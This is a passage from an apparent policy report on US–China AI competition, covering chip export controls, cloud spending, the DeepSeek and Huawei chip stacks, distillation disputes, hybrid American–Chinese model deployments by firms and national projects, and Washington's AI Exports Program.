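| Connectivity infrastructure | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The American score for semiconductors is lower than Nvidia's success would suggest because Rhodium Group averages scores for manufacturing equipment, materials and fabrication, and leaves out chip design, where American companies are strongest. The score does reflect how much the American stack depends on allies. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, control about 85 per cent of the market for the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them.

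Like BCG's indicators, the index measures supply, so it can't show which countries' products a buyer in Brazil combines. It also includes sales in the suppliers' home markets. But China leads in devices, the United States leads in cloud and the two are almost level in models, so a buyer who wanted the strongest supplier at every layer would use both American and Chinese technology.

The American lead in cloud infrastructure is growing. According to Rhodium Group, US companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. BCG (2026) counts all capital spending by the largest technology companies and so finds a smaller gap for 2025, about six to one, with more than $400 billion in the United States and $63 billion in China. It expects the American figure to pass $800 billion in 2026. Chan points out that Alibaba, one of the biggest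 Chinese investors, plans to spend about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Estimates of computing power also differ. CSET gives the United States 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one that leaves a tenth for all other countries. These figures come from the research group Epoch AI and date from April 2025. BCG cites a newer estimate, from the research firm Exponential View, that puts American AI computing power at eight times China's. The two estimates use different methods, so they don't establish that the gap has grown, though growth would fit the spending figures. The gap in total data-centre capacity is much smaller, with more than 50 gigawatts in the United States, 31 in China and 12 in the EU at the end of 2025, but much of that capacity runs websites, databases and other ordinary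 software.

### Huawei's chips and China's clouds abroad

Huawei sells telecom equipment in most third countries, but it has had very little success there with AI chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would deploy about 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026, and her office withdrew the remarks the next day. Huawei also sought partners for small exports to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Rhodium Group reports that all these efforts "fizzled under the threat of US backlash" and mentions no deliveries.

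Washington made that threat in several ways. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said that Ascend chips contain American technology, so using them could violate US export controls even outside China. The US government then made some trade deals conditional on alignment with its controls, including one with Malaysia in October 2025. In November 2025 it also offered an alternative by allowing the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

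A data-centre owner in Kuala Lumpur who installs a few hundred Ascend chips therefore risks losing access to the Nvidia chips that nearly all the centre's customers want. Few owners would take that risk to try a weaker product. This is the clearest case so far of a rule that depends on the supplier's nationality, and it applies to buyers who are neither American nor Chinese.

A chip shortage probably doesn't explain why such small deals collapsed, even though Chinese customers want more Ascend chips than Huawei can make. Chan says Huawei planned to produce 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and 3,000 is less than half a per cent of that. Beijing could easily have spared so few for a showcase abroad. Pressure from Washington and lukewarm demand are better explanations, though the shortage would certainly have limited any larger deal.

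Chinese cloud companies have got further abroad, where they serve customers from cloud regions, or groups of data centres that each cover one area. Alibaba has regions in countries including Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Japan, Germany and Mexico, and Huawei has them in Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Brazil. According to Chan, Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are all expanding their AI services abroad, especially in emerging markets. But Rhodium Group finds that Chinese providers have been almost completely sidelined in the global market for AI computing. Both can be true because a company can rent out storage and ordinary servers in a country without having many advanced AI chips there.

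Chinese clouds do not necessarily run on Chinese chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, owned by the local group YTL. US export rules now threaten to end such arrangements.

### DeepSeek V4 on Ascend

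DeepSeek's V4 is the best evidence that a separate Chinese stack is forming. According to BCG, DeepSeek optimised V4 for Ascend chips for inference (running the finished model to answer requests), but training still relied at least partly on Nvidia's chips. Inference is much easier to move to a new chip than training, because each answer needs only a small group of chips, and if one group fails, another can take over. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model for weeks and exchange results constantly, so slow connections or a faulty kernel can hold up the entire job.

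V4 shows that a leading Chinese model can serve customers using Chinese chips. A state-funded data centre in Chengdu has to use domestic chips, but it can still run a leading model. A foreign government could in principle buy the same combination of chips and model, which BCG expects to appeal to countries with little money.

It does not show that China can train its best models without Nvidia. In May 2026, a month after the release, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that China trailed the United States mainly in computing power. According to Rhodium Group, he said the largest American models had 800 billion active parameters (those used to process any one token), while Chinese developers were still in the tens of billions and "far from being able to train" at the American scale.

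V4 is also weak evidence that the model layer is splitting. DeepSeek used Nvidia chips in training, so the model must run on them as well. Tuning a finished model for one more type of chip lets users run it on more hardware.

The Chinese part of the package also depends on foreign suppliers. Rhodium Group finds that foreign companies still hold roughly three-quarters of China's market for chipmaking equipment. US controls ban sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, so Huawei relies on limited stockpiles until a Chinese company, ChangXin Memory Technologies, can make enough. ChangXin was aiming for mass production in 2026 but had not yet proved it could deliver.

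### How Chinese laboratories get American computing power

Domestic companies supplied nearly 41 per cent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan cites. Nvidia had 90 per cent or more of the market before 2023. Foreign chips still made up most sales in 2025, two years after the US government tightened its export controls.

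In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, loosened its policy on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The change had less effect than it might have, because Beijing also restricts the use of Nvidia's chips.

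Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) spelled out in May. Quartz (2026) reports that the guidance was prompted by suspicion that Chinese AI companies had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Renting is simpler. A Malaysian or Singaporean company buys the chips, and a laboratory in Beijing uses them over the internet.

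A new American rule on this remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to align the treatment of remote access with the existing controls on physical shipments. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, in another country under a US arms embargo or in Macau.

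"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of late 2024 on 2,048 chips with the same score, for a total of 2.7 times the threshold. A Chinese start-up that needs 100 chips to answer customers' questions can stay below the limit, but a laboratory that trains large models can't.

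The threshold also applies to linked data centres taken together, so operators will find it hard to avoid by dividing a customer's work among several sites. The control covers installed chips if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so it may still change the details. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier deployments could be contested.

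For third countries, the more important part of the rule may be its new licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion to China. Qualifying buyers based in the United States are exempt. Amazon can therefore expand a data centre in Johor more easily than Malaysia's YTL can, and a Malaysian bank that wants the newest Nvidia chips may find it simplest to rent them from an American cloud provider. The chip rule thus steers buyers towards American clouds, which is a mild form of bundling on the American side.

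The restriction depends on where the customer is based and doesn't cover the model. A Thai bank can still run Qwen on rented Nvidia chips in Singapore, because the bank isn't Chinese. If Alibaba rented the same chips to sell the bank the same service, the data centre would probably need a licence. The rule therefore allows the most common kind of hybrid stack but makes it harder for a Chinese cloud company to offer it.

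Its stated aim, as quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to weaken Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. The immediate background was the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. US authorities are investigating whether the company diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

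Early reports suggest that Chinese laboratories depend on rented chips. The Business Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. It also reports that the rule could delay the next flagship model from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) until 2027. Data centres in Asia have begun to look for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell about 7 per cent between the end of October and late November. Prices can fall for other reasons, and a few weeks is too short a period to judge.

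### The dispute over distillation

Chinese laboratories can also save computing power through distillation, which means training on the answers of stronger American models. A developer sends many questions to the stronger model, records its answers and, if possible, its reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. This takes less computing power because the stronger model's owner has already done much of the trial and error. Companies regularly distill their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of that company's terms.

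Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models on a large scale. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns, which used networks of accounts to hide who was behind them, according to Chan. These companies have a commercial interest in the accusation, and they hold most of the evidence. Chan takes the campaigns seriously but doubts that they fully explain Chinese progress. He argues that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise the Chinese laboratories' published innovations as genuine. Rhodium Group finds it hard to tell how much of the progress depends on American inputs, because nobody can reliably see who is distilling models or renting computing power.

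Countermeasures may provide a better test. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes safeguards that Anthropic introduced in October 2026 to stop users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. Z.AI then missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and one of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on better protection against distillation. If so, distillation had been saving Z.AI considerable time. However, the company released the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 that month, and says that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Losing access to American models' answers seems to slow Chinese laboratories without stopping them.

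On 20 October China's commerce ministry attributed the rise of Chinese AI companies to long-term basic research and sustained investment, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry was responding to an American ban on Chinese AI in federal civilian agencies and to sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets, and it did not address distillation directly. Alibaba and Zhipu, like Liang at DeepSeek, have been more open about hardware, publicly acknowledging that a shortage of computing power holds them back.

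The Chinese government's answer to the remote-access rule was sharper. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China has the means to carry out that threat. It produces about 79 per cent of the world's germanium, which is used in the fibre-optic cables that connect data centres, and it restricted exports of the metal in 2023. Similar restrictions would raise costs for data centres in third countries as well as American ones.

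### What more Chinese chips would change

A company in Bangkok can choose freely among AI models and somewhat less freely among clouds. It has hardly any choice among advanced chips, because almost all those available are American designs sold with American conditions. The forecast of a forced choice therefore only partly fits the chip market. Third countries are not dividing into Nvidia and Huawei camps, since Huawei has barely begun to sell to them.

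Larger Chinese output could change that. Rhodium Group estimates that China will be able to make the processors for about 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 under pessimistic assumptions, and for more than 6 million if half of the processors work and Huawei gets half of the available factory capacity. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its considerably more powerful Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Limited supplies of high-bandwidth memory could keep the number of finished Ascend chips far below either estimate. Chinese customers would also get the chips first, because Beijing wants AI in most of its economy within a few years.

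If Huawei had enough chips left over for export, Washington's threats would lose some of their force. A country that can buy only 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips has to stay on good terms with Washington, but one that could fill its data centres with them might risk angering it. Huawei's prices would have to be low enough to offset higher running costs. Its CloudMatrix system needs about 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's comparable system for the same computing power, so a 100-megawatt site with Huawei's equipment can do only as much computing as a 40-megawatt site with Nvidia's. That matters less in the Gulf, where energy is cheap, than in places with strained grids.

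A country with Huawei data centres could still run American open-weight models, because PyTorch and vLLM can run them on Huawei's Ascend chips. It probably could not run the best closed American models there, since their developers have no reason to port them to Ascend, but it could still reach them over the internet from data centres elsewhere. The greater risk to mixing American and Chinese technology would come from the Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek and Alibaba have to keep their models fast on Nvidia's chips while their foreign users and much of their own computing depend on those chips. If they had plenty of Ascend chips at home and foreign customers who used them, they would have less reason to do so.

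## Case studies: companies and national projects that combine the two

Huawei has sold few AI chips outside China, so a hybrid stack in a third country nearly always runs a Chinese open-weight model on American chips. A customer can rent that combination from a cloud company or assemble it from free software. Companies do this mainly to save money and keep control of their data, while the usual aim of national projects is a model that handles local languages well.

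### How to build a hybrid stack

Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants AI to answer customers' messages in Indonesian and Javanese. An engineer chooses a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, reads the licence and downloads the weights from Hugging Face. At two bytes per parameter, the files take up about 64 gigabytes.

The engineer then adapts the model to the bank's work, using perhaps 50,000 old messages paired with good replies. Retraining all the parameters would be expensive, so many developers use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation. A model keeps much of what it has learned in large tables of numbers. If one table, W, has d rows and d columns, the method leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

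adapted table = W + B × A

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. Training changes only B and A, which together contain 2dr numbers, while W contains d². With d = 4,096 and r = 16, that is about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8 per cent of the 16.8 million in W. A few chips are enough for this training, which produces a small file that the bank loads together with the original model.

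This teaches the model the bank's tone, products and rules. It works less well for a language the model barely knows. For that, developers continue the original training on billions of words of ordinary text in the language. This costs far more, and mostly national projects do it.

The bank runs the adapted model on Nvidia chips with a tool such as vLLM. The chips can be in its own building, an Indonesian data centre or an American company's cloud region. Owning the machines gives the bank the most control, but they cost the same however many messages customers send. If eight rented chips cost $20 an hour in total, they cost $14,400 a month, which would buy about 8.4 billion tokens from Kimi K2.6 at its May 2026 price. Paying by the token is usually cheaper for a small user.

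Finally, the bank adds a router to choose a model for each request. The simplest router follows fixed rules, such as sending balance enquiries to Qwen and disputed loans to a closed American model. Another tries the cheaper model first and passes the task on if the answer fails a check. The router can also remove names and account numbers before anything leaves the bank. It should usually keep a long conversation with one model, because suppliers charge much less for rereading text they have recently processed, and a new model would have to read everything at full price.

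Rhodium Group describes the same division of labour, with closed models for complex work, cheap open-weight ones for routine tasks and a company's own machines for sensitive data. It traces part of the demand to Anthropic's sudden suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In a similar suspension, the Jakarta bank would lose its best model but could send the difficult tasks to Qwen and accept more mistakes.

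### What routing saves

The two models behind BCG's price comparison for May 2026 were Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at $1.71 per million tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at $11.25. If a firm sends a share *s* of its tokens to Kimi and the rest to GPT-5.5, then

cost per million tokens = s × $1.71 + (1 − s) × $11.25

For a share of 80 per cent, the cost is $1.37 + $2.25 = $3.62, 68 per cent less than using GPT-5.5 for everything. OpenAI would still receive 62 per cent of the $3.62.

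The sum assumes that Kimi does its share of the work equally well and in the same number of tokens. Both assumptions are generous. The table adds two plausible problems, with costs per million tokens of the original work:

| Arrangement | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 for everything | $11.25 | – |
| 80% to Kimi K2.6 | $3.62 | 68% |
| The same, but GPT-5.5 redoes a tenth of Kimi's work | $4.52 | 60% |
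| The same, and Kimi also needs 50% more tokens | $5.20 | 54% |

Retries alone are unlikely to cancel out the saving, because GPT-5.5 would have to redo about 85 per cent of Kimi's work before routing cost as much as using GPT-5.5 from the start. Unnoticed errors are a bigger danger. A bank that misquotes a fee to 10,000 customers could lose more than it saved in a year.

Routing also has fixed costs, such as a security review, tests of each new model and the engineers who maintain the router. A firm that uses a billion tokens a month would save about $7,600 a month in the simple case, which might not pay for one engineer. The American telecom company AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. At that volume, the same calculation gives savings of about $340,000 a day, though such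 a large customer would presumably negotiate a discount.

The price gap between Chinese and American flagship models has narrowed since May. In October, Moonshot priced its new flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much. A firm that moved 80 per cent of its tokens to Kimi K3.1 Pro would save 40 per cent if it had been using Opus 5.5 and nothing if it had been using GPT-6.1 Sol.

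Small Chinese models are still very cheap. Park gives an input price of $0.14 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash, against $5.00 for GPT-5.5. Routing therefore saves money increasingly by sending tasks to small models that can handle them. Cost is a weaker reason to choose the best Chinese models, although their open weights still give buyers control that no closed model offers.

### How far open-weight models lag

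Routing is worthwhile only while open-weight models are good enough for most tasks and closed models are clearly better at some. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

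Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A separate Epoch AI comparison gives an average of three months. These estimates agree well, but they all depend on benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models?* suggests that the choice of benchmark matters a good deal. Across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones.

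One likely reason is that developers can deliberately tune a model to public test questions, or the questions can end up in its training text by accident. A company's own tasks are more like a private test, so the real lag for the Jakarta bank may be longer than three months. The bank can check this cheaply by giving both models a few hundred old cases.

Closed models remain in demand even when open models lag only a short time behind. Interconnects argues that the cost of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Tinder's technology chief, quoted by 机器之心, thinks today's frontier closed models are already good enough for about 90 per cent of the company's tasks. If so, an open model that reaches their level a few months later could take over most of that work.

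A buyer can also combine open and closed models without using a Chinese one. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier in Raschka's comparison. Replacing Kimi with Ergo would set a buyer back about three months in model progress, which is a real disadvantage but hardly lock-in.

### American companies that switched

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase is the best-known case. In June 2026 its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that the company had cut its AI spending nearly in half while its token use kept growing. According to 高's *美国科技企业悄然转向中国AI模型，Coinbase带头用上GLM与Kimi*, routine work goes by default to Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi 2.7, engineers can still choose frontier models for complex planning, and several models check one another's work in code review.

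Armstrong described Coinbase's Chinese defaults more cautiously than many headlines did. EconDash's *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low* quotes him as writing that the company was "experimenting with defaulting to open weight models". He did not publish the amounts.

Coinbase also changed several things at once. The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models* reports that it introduced automatic routing and raised its cache hit rate, the share of input text that a supplier has recently processed, from 5 to 60 per cent. If a supplier charges a tenth of the normal price for such text, the higher rate alone cuts input costs by about 52 per cent. The reported improvement was in one tool, LibreChat, so it probably didn't apply to the whole bill. Still, better caching could explain much of the saving, and Coinbase might have achieved part of it without any Chinese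 model.

Airbnb built its customer service agent on 13 models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen and seldom used OpenAI's latest models in the live product, because others were faster and cheaper. Lung (2025) reported in *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app* that the agent reduced the number of users who needed a live representative by 15 per cent. By early 2026 the company's assistant was resolving more than 40 per cent of issues without a human, up from about a third in the previous quarter, according to Airbnb (2026).

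These results measure the value of an AI agent, and neither compares Qwen with another model. Airbnb is better evidence of how a large company buys AI. It used American and Chinese models in one product and assigned work to them by speed and price.

Lindy, a start-up that sells AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, which its chief executive says saves millions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Lindy's AI bill had previously exceeded its payroll, according to 观察者网's *又一美国科技巨头，悄然转向中国大模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company had depended just as heavily on Claude before it switched, so its reliance on DeepSeek may not be permanent.

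Other companies have built products on Chinese model weights. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026 and only later disclosed that it had started from Kimi, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. The legal AI company Harvey built its first in-house model, Harvey Tenet, on Kimi K3 and calls its results on complex legal tasks state of the art, according to Chen (2026) in Global Times, *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*. Lawyers who use Harvey Tenet may have no contact with Moonshot, the developer of Kimi.

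AT&T runs about 40 per cent of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70 per cent within a year. 机器之心 presents China as the biggest winner from such moves, but some open models are American, and AT&T's figure does not show how much of the work runs on Chinese ones.

### Hosting and the use of separate partners

Companies can use a Chinese model without sending data to China. Coinbase runs the weights on its own servers, according to 观察者网. Many smaller users pay hosting companies such as Featherless, which keep the data in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*.

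The big American clouds sell the same combination. Amazon and Microsoft offered DeepSeek's R1 within weeks of its release in January 2025. By the end of that year, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offered several Chinese open-weight models from their own data centres. This is strong evidence against bundling, because the American companies best placed to sell a purely American package chose to include Chinese models.

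Apple, by contrast, works with Alibaba in China and OpenAI elsewhere, and in January 2026 it agreed to also use Google's Gemini models outside China. BCG treats separate stacks as a necessity for multinationals that operate in China. Apple uses both countries' AI, but each customer gets only one side's, so the case supports the claim that the two home markets are separate. It is weak evidence about a company in Bangkok, where both sides' models are on sale.

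### Companies in third countries

The evidence from third countries is thinner and rarely includes savings figures. *Indian Companies Increasingly Turn To Chinese LLMs* (2026) relays Nikkei's reporting that Indian companies use models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to limit their AI costs. An investor told Nikkei that several consumer technology start-ups he had met since mid-2025 used Chinese open-weight models. India has kept Huawei out of its 5G networks, so its companies treat Chinese models quite differently from Chinese telecom equipment.

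The Singapore bank OCBC is a clearer example of mixing American and Chinese models within one firm. By mid-2025 it had built about 30 internal tools on open models, using Google's Gemma to summarise documents, Qwen to help write code and DeepSeek to analyse market trends. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, installed DeepSeek in its main data centre in the same year, while the Saudi data authority was building ALLaM on an American base model.

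Sataua (2026) reported in *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* that the German industrial group Siemens has also experimented with moving daily operations to Chinese models. Yasir Atalan of CSIS, quoted in the same article, expects companies to use an open-source model for one task and Claude for another rather than migrate entirely.

### National models on foreign foundations

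Governments often talk about AI sovereignty, but training a large model from nothing is expensive. Many national and publicly supported projects therefore start from foreign weights and add local languages. Several have changed their starting point:

| Project | Earlier base | Later base |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | Own model, 2023; Llama and Gemma, 2024–25 | Gemma and Qwen, 2025 |
| ABEJA (Japan) | Mistral's Mixtral, 2024 | Qwen, 2025 |
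| SK Telecom's A.X (South Korea) | Qwen, mid-2025 | Own model, end of 2025 |
| Sarvam (India) | Llama 2, 2023; Mistral Small, 2025 | Own models, 2026 |
| K2 Think (United Arab Emirates) | Qwen, 2025 | Own model, 2026 |

AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. In November 2025 it released a 32-billion-parameter version built on Qwen3, with further training on more than 100 billion tokens of South-East Asian text. The same generation of SEA-LION includes a version built on Google's Gemma, so AI Singapore had added a Chinese supplier while keeping an American one, although many news reports described the Qwen release as a move from American to Chinese technology. Other developers can also build on SEA-LION. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI started partly from a SEA-LION version of Gemma, so it builds on both American and Singaporean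 work.

Japan is a close American ally, but its government's subsidies for computing power have helped to pay for Japanese versions of Chinese models. ABEJA, one of the subsidised developers, replaced a French base model with a Chinese one within a year. ELYZA, a Tokyo company that first became known for Japanese versions of Llama, released reasoning models built on Qwen in 2025.

One developer in South Korea and one in the United Arab Emirates moved from a Chinese base model to their own. SK Telecom built its A.X 4.0 model on China's Qwen, but trained A.X K1 from scratch for a government competition to create a sovereign Korean model. The first version of the Emirati reasoning model K2 Think also started from Qwen and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras, but its developers later switched to their own base model. Neither project adopted an American base model, as a country choosing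 the American side might have done.

African projects also build on models from both countries. Nigeria's government-backed N-ATLaS, which covers Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English, starts from Llama 3. Sunflower, from the Ugandan non-profit Sunbird AI, covers Ugandan languages and starts from Qwen 3. A small team can do this because the foreign lab has already paid for most of the training.

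The projects in the table seem to have trained on American-designed chips regardless of which base model they chose. The choice of model therefore appears not to be bundled with the choice of hardware. The projects' switches between base models also suggest that changing the base is fairly easy. A project can reuse its local text, its tests and much of its software with the next model, although it must pay for the additional training again.

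### Buyers that refuse Chinese models

In January 2026 the South Korean government eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, from its competition. Naver had used parts of a Qwen model to process images, so its entry failed the requirement for independent development. This is one of the few documented exclusions over a model's origin. The rule excluded foreign weights in general, so weights from Meta would presumably have failed too.

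Companies more often refuse a Chinese developer's own service than its models. Toyota and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries barred employees from using DeepSeek in early 2025, citing information security. Microsoft prohibits its staff from using DeepSeek's app but sells the company's models on its own cloud. The two policies are consistent because the app sends users' text to servers in China, while a model running in Microsoft's data centre does not.

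Hosting the weights elsewhere addresses only part of the objection. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Sataua that start-ups risked exposing code and user data to foreign surveillance and overlooked weaknesses in the models themselves. A buyer that runs the model itself sharply reduces the surveillance risk, but any flaws from the model's training remain.

American politicians have directly pressed companies that use Chinese AI. In April 2026 two House committees began investigating Airbnb and Anysphere (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). By the end of July they had held "productive discussions" with both companies, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026), and had extended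 the inquiry. In a letter to the delivery company DoorDash, the committees acknowledged that Chinese open-weight models could offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation (quoted in House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

The legal risk is harder to measure. Washington put Zhipu on its export blacklist in January 2025. The listing restricts American exports to Zhipu but does not by itself forbid anyone to run Zhipu's published weights, so Coinbase can use GLM. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned of further sanctions to protect American intellectual property, Chan and O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Cheaper, open and intelligent*. A cautious company may avoid Chinese models because it can't predict the rules, and it is unlikely to announce that decision.

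### Why the published cases mislead

The published cases overstate how common hybrid stacks are. Journalists write about companies that switch, not about a bank that tests Kimi, finds too many errors and stays with GPT, or one that never considered Kimi. Chief executives also like to announce savings, and Chinese state media have an interest in reporting American customers.

Open-weight models are still far from the norm in large organisations, except in a few areas such as highly regulated industries, according to *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026). An executive at the consulting firm PwC told Kulp that clients often asked about open-weight models, but that he did not see them in use at scale.

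The share of American AI start-ups using Chinese open-source models may be 16 to 24 per cent, well below the widely repeated estimate of about 80 per cent cited by 观察者网. The higher figure seems to come from Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, who was talking only about start-ups that already used open models. He later put those at 20 to 30 per cent of all start-ups, which gives the lower range.

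Some bias works in the other direction. Sataua notes that few companies disclose that they use Chinese models, and anyone can download one without telling its developer. Anysphere disclosed its use of Kimi only after releasing Composer 2. Congressional letters give American companies a further reason to stay silent, and foreign firms that sell to the US government may have a similar reason.

The cases are therefore good evidence on whether a hybrid stack works, but they don't reliably show how many organisations run one. Most of the companies are American, while the forecast concerns third countries, where BCG sees more room to combine American and Chinese technology. If Airbnb and Coinbase can combine the two under congressional scrutiny, a bank in Jakarta should face fewer obstacles, provided its own government and its American suppliers continue to allow it.

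## How governments respond to pressure to choose

A bank in Jakarta can combine American and Chinese AI only while governments allow it. Since 2025 Washington has promoted American AI as a complete package, and in 2026 it began telling partners that they could not also join a Chinese organisation. Dozens of governments have signed up to one side's initiative, but signing commits them to little. What they buy and what they let their companies use are better evidence of whether they have chosen a side.

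### The AI Exports Program

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. The order accompanied the administration's AI Action Plan, which offers the full American stack to any country willing to join an American alliance. According to Ryan Hass in Fulcrum's *US-China AI Competition*, the reasoning is that countries that adopt the whole stack will be locked into American technology and standards.

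The program invites groups of companies to propose export packages. Each package must combine computing hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and the companies must name the countries they want to sell to. For example, a group could offer software for reading X-rays to a health ministry, together with the model, cloud service and data centre behind it. The government chooses some packages as priorities and can support them with loans, guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. The companies still need the usual export licences.

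The order makes bundling official policy, but so far the bundle is only an offer. The order does not prohibit a ministry that buys an American package from running Qwen in another office.

The best-known American AI deals are hard to credit to the AI Exports Program. The Commerce Department approved Nvidia chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, while it was still asking companies how the program should work. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the program could end up approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, finds the government's lending bodies difficult to use for AI exports and describes market forces as the main driver of adoption. If a customer would have bought Nvidia's chips without government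 help, the sale is evidence of demand for the chips but only weak evidence of the customer's political alignment.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the diplomatic side of the American effort. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and computing power for AI. The founders were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, the Pax Silica Declaration had 25 signatories (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026). Ten of them, including the EU, Germany and Kazakhstan, joined around the time of a summit in Washington in late June (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

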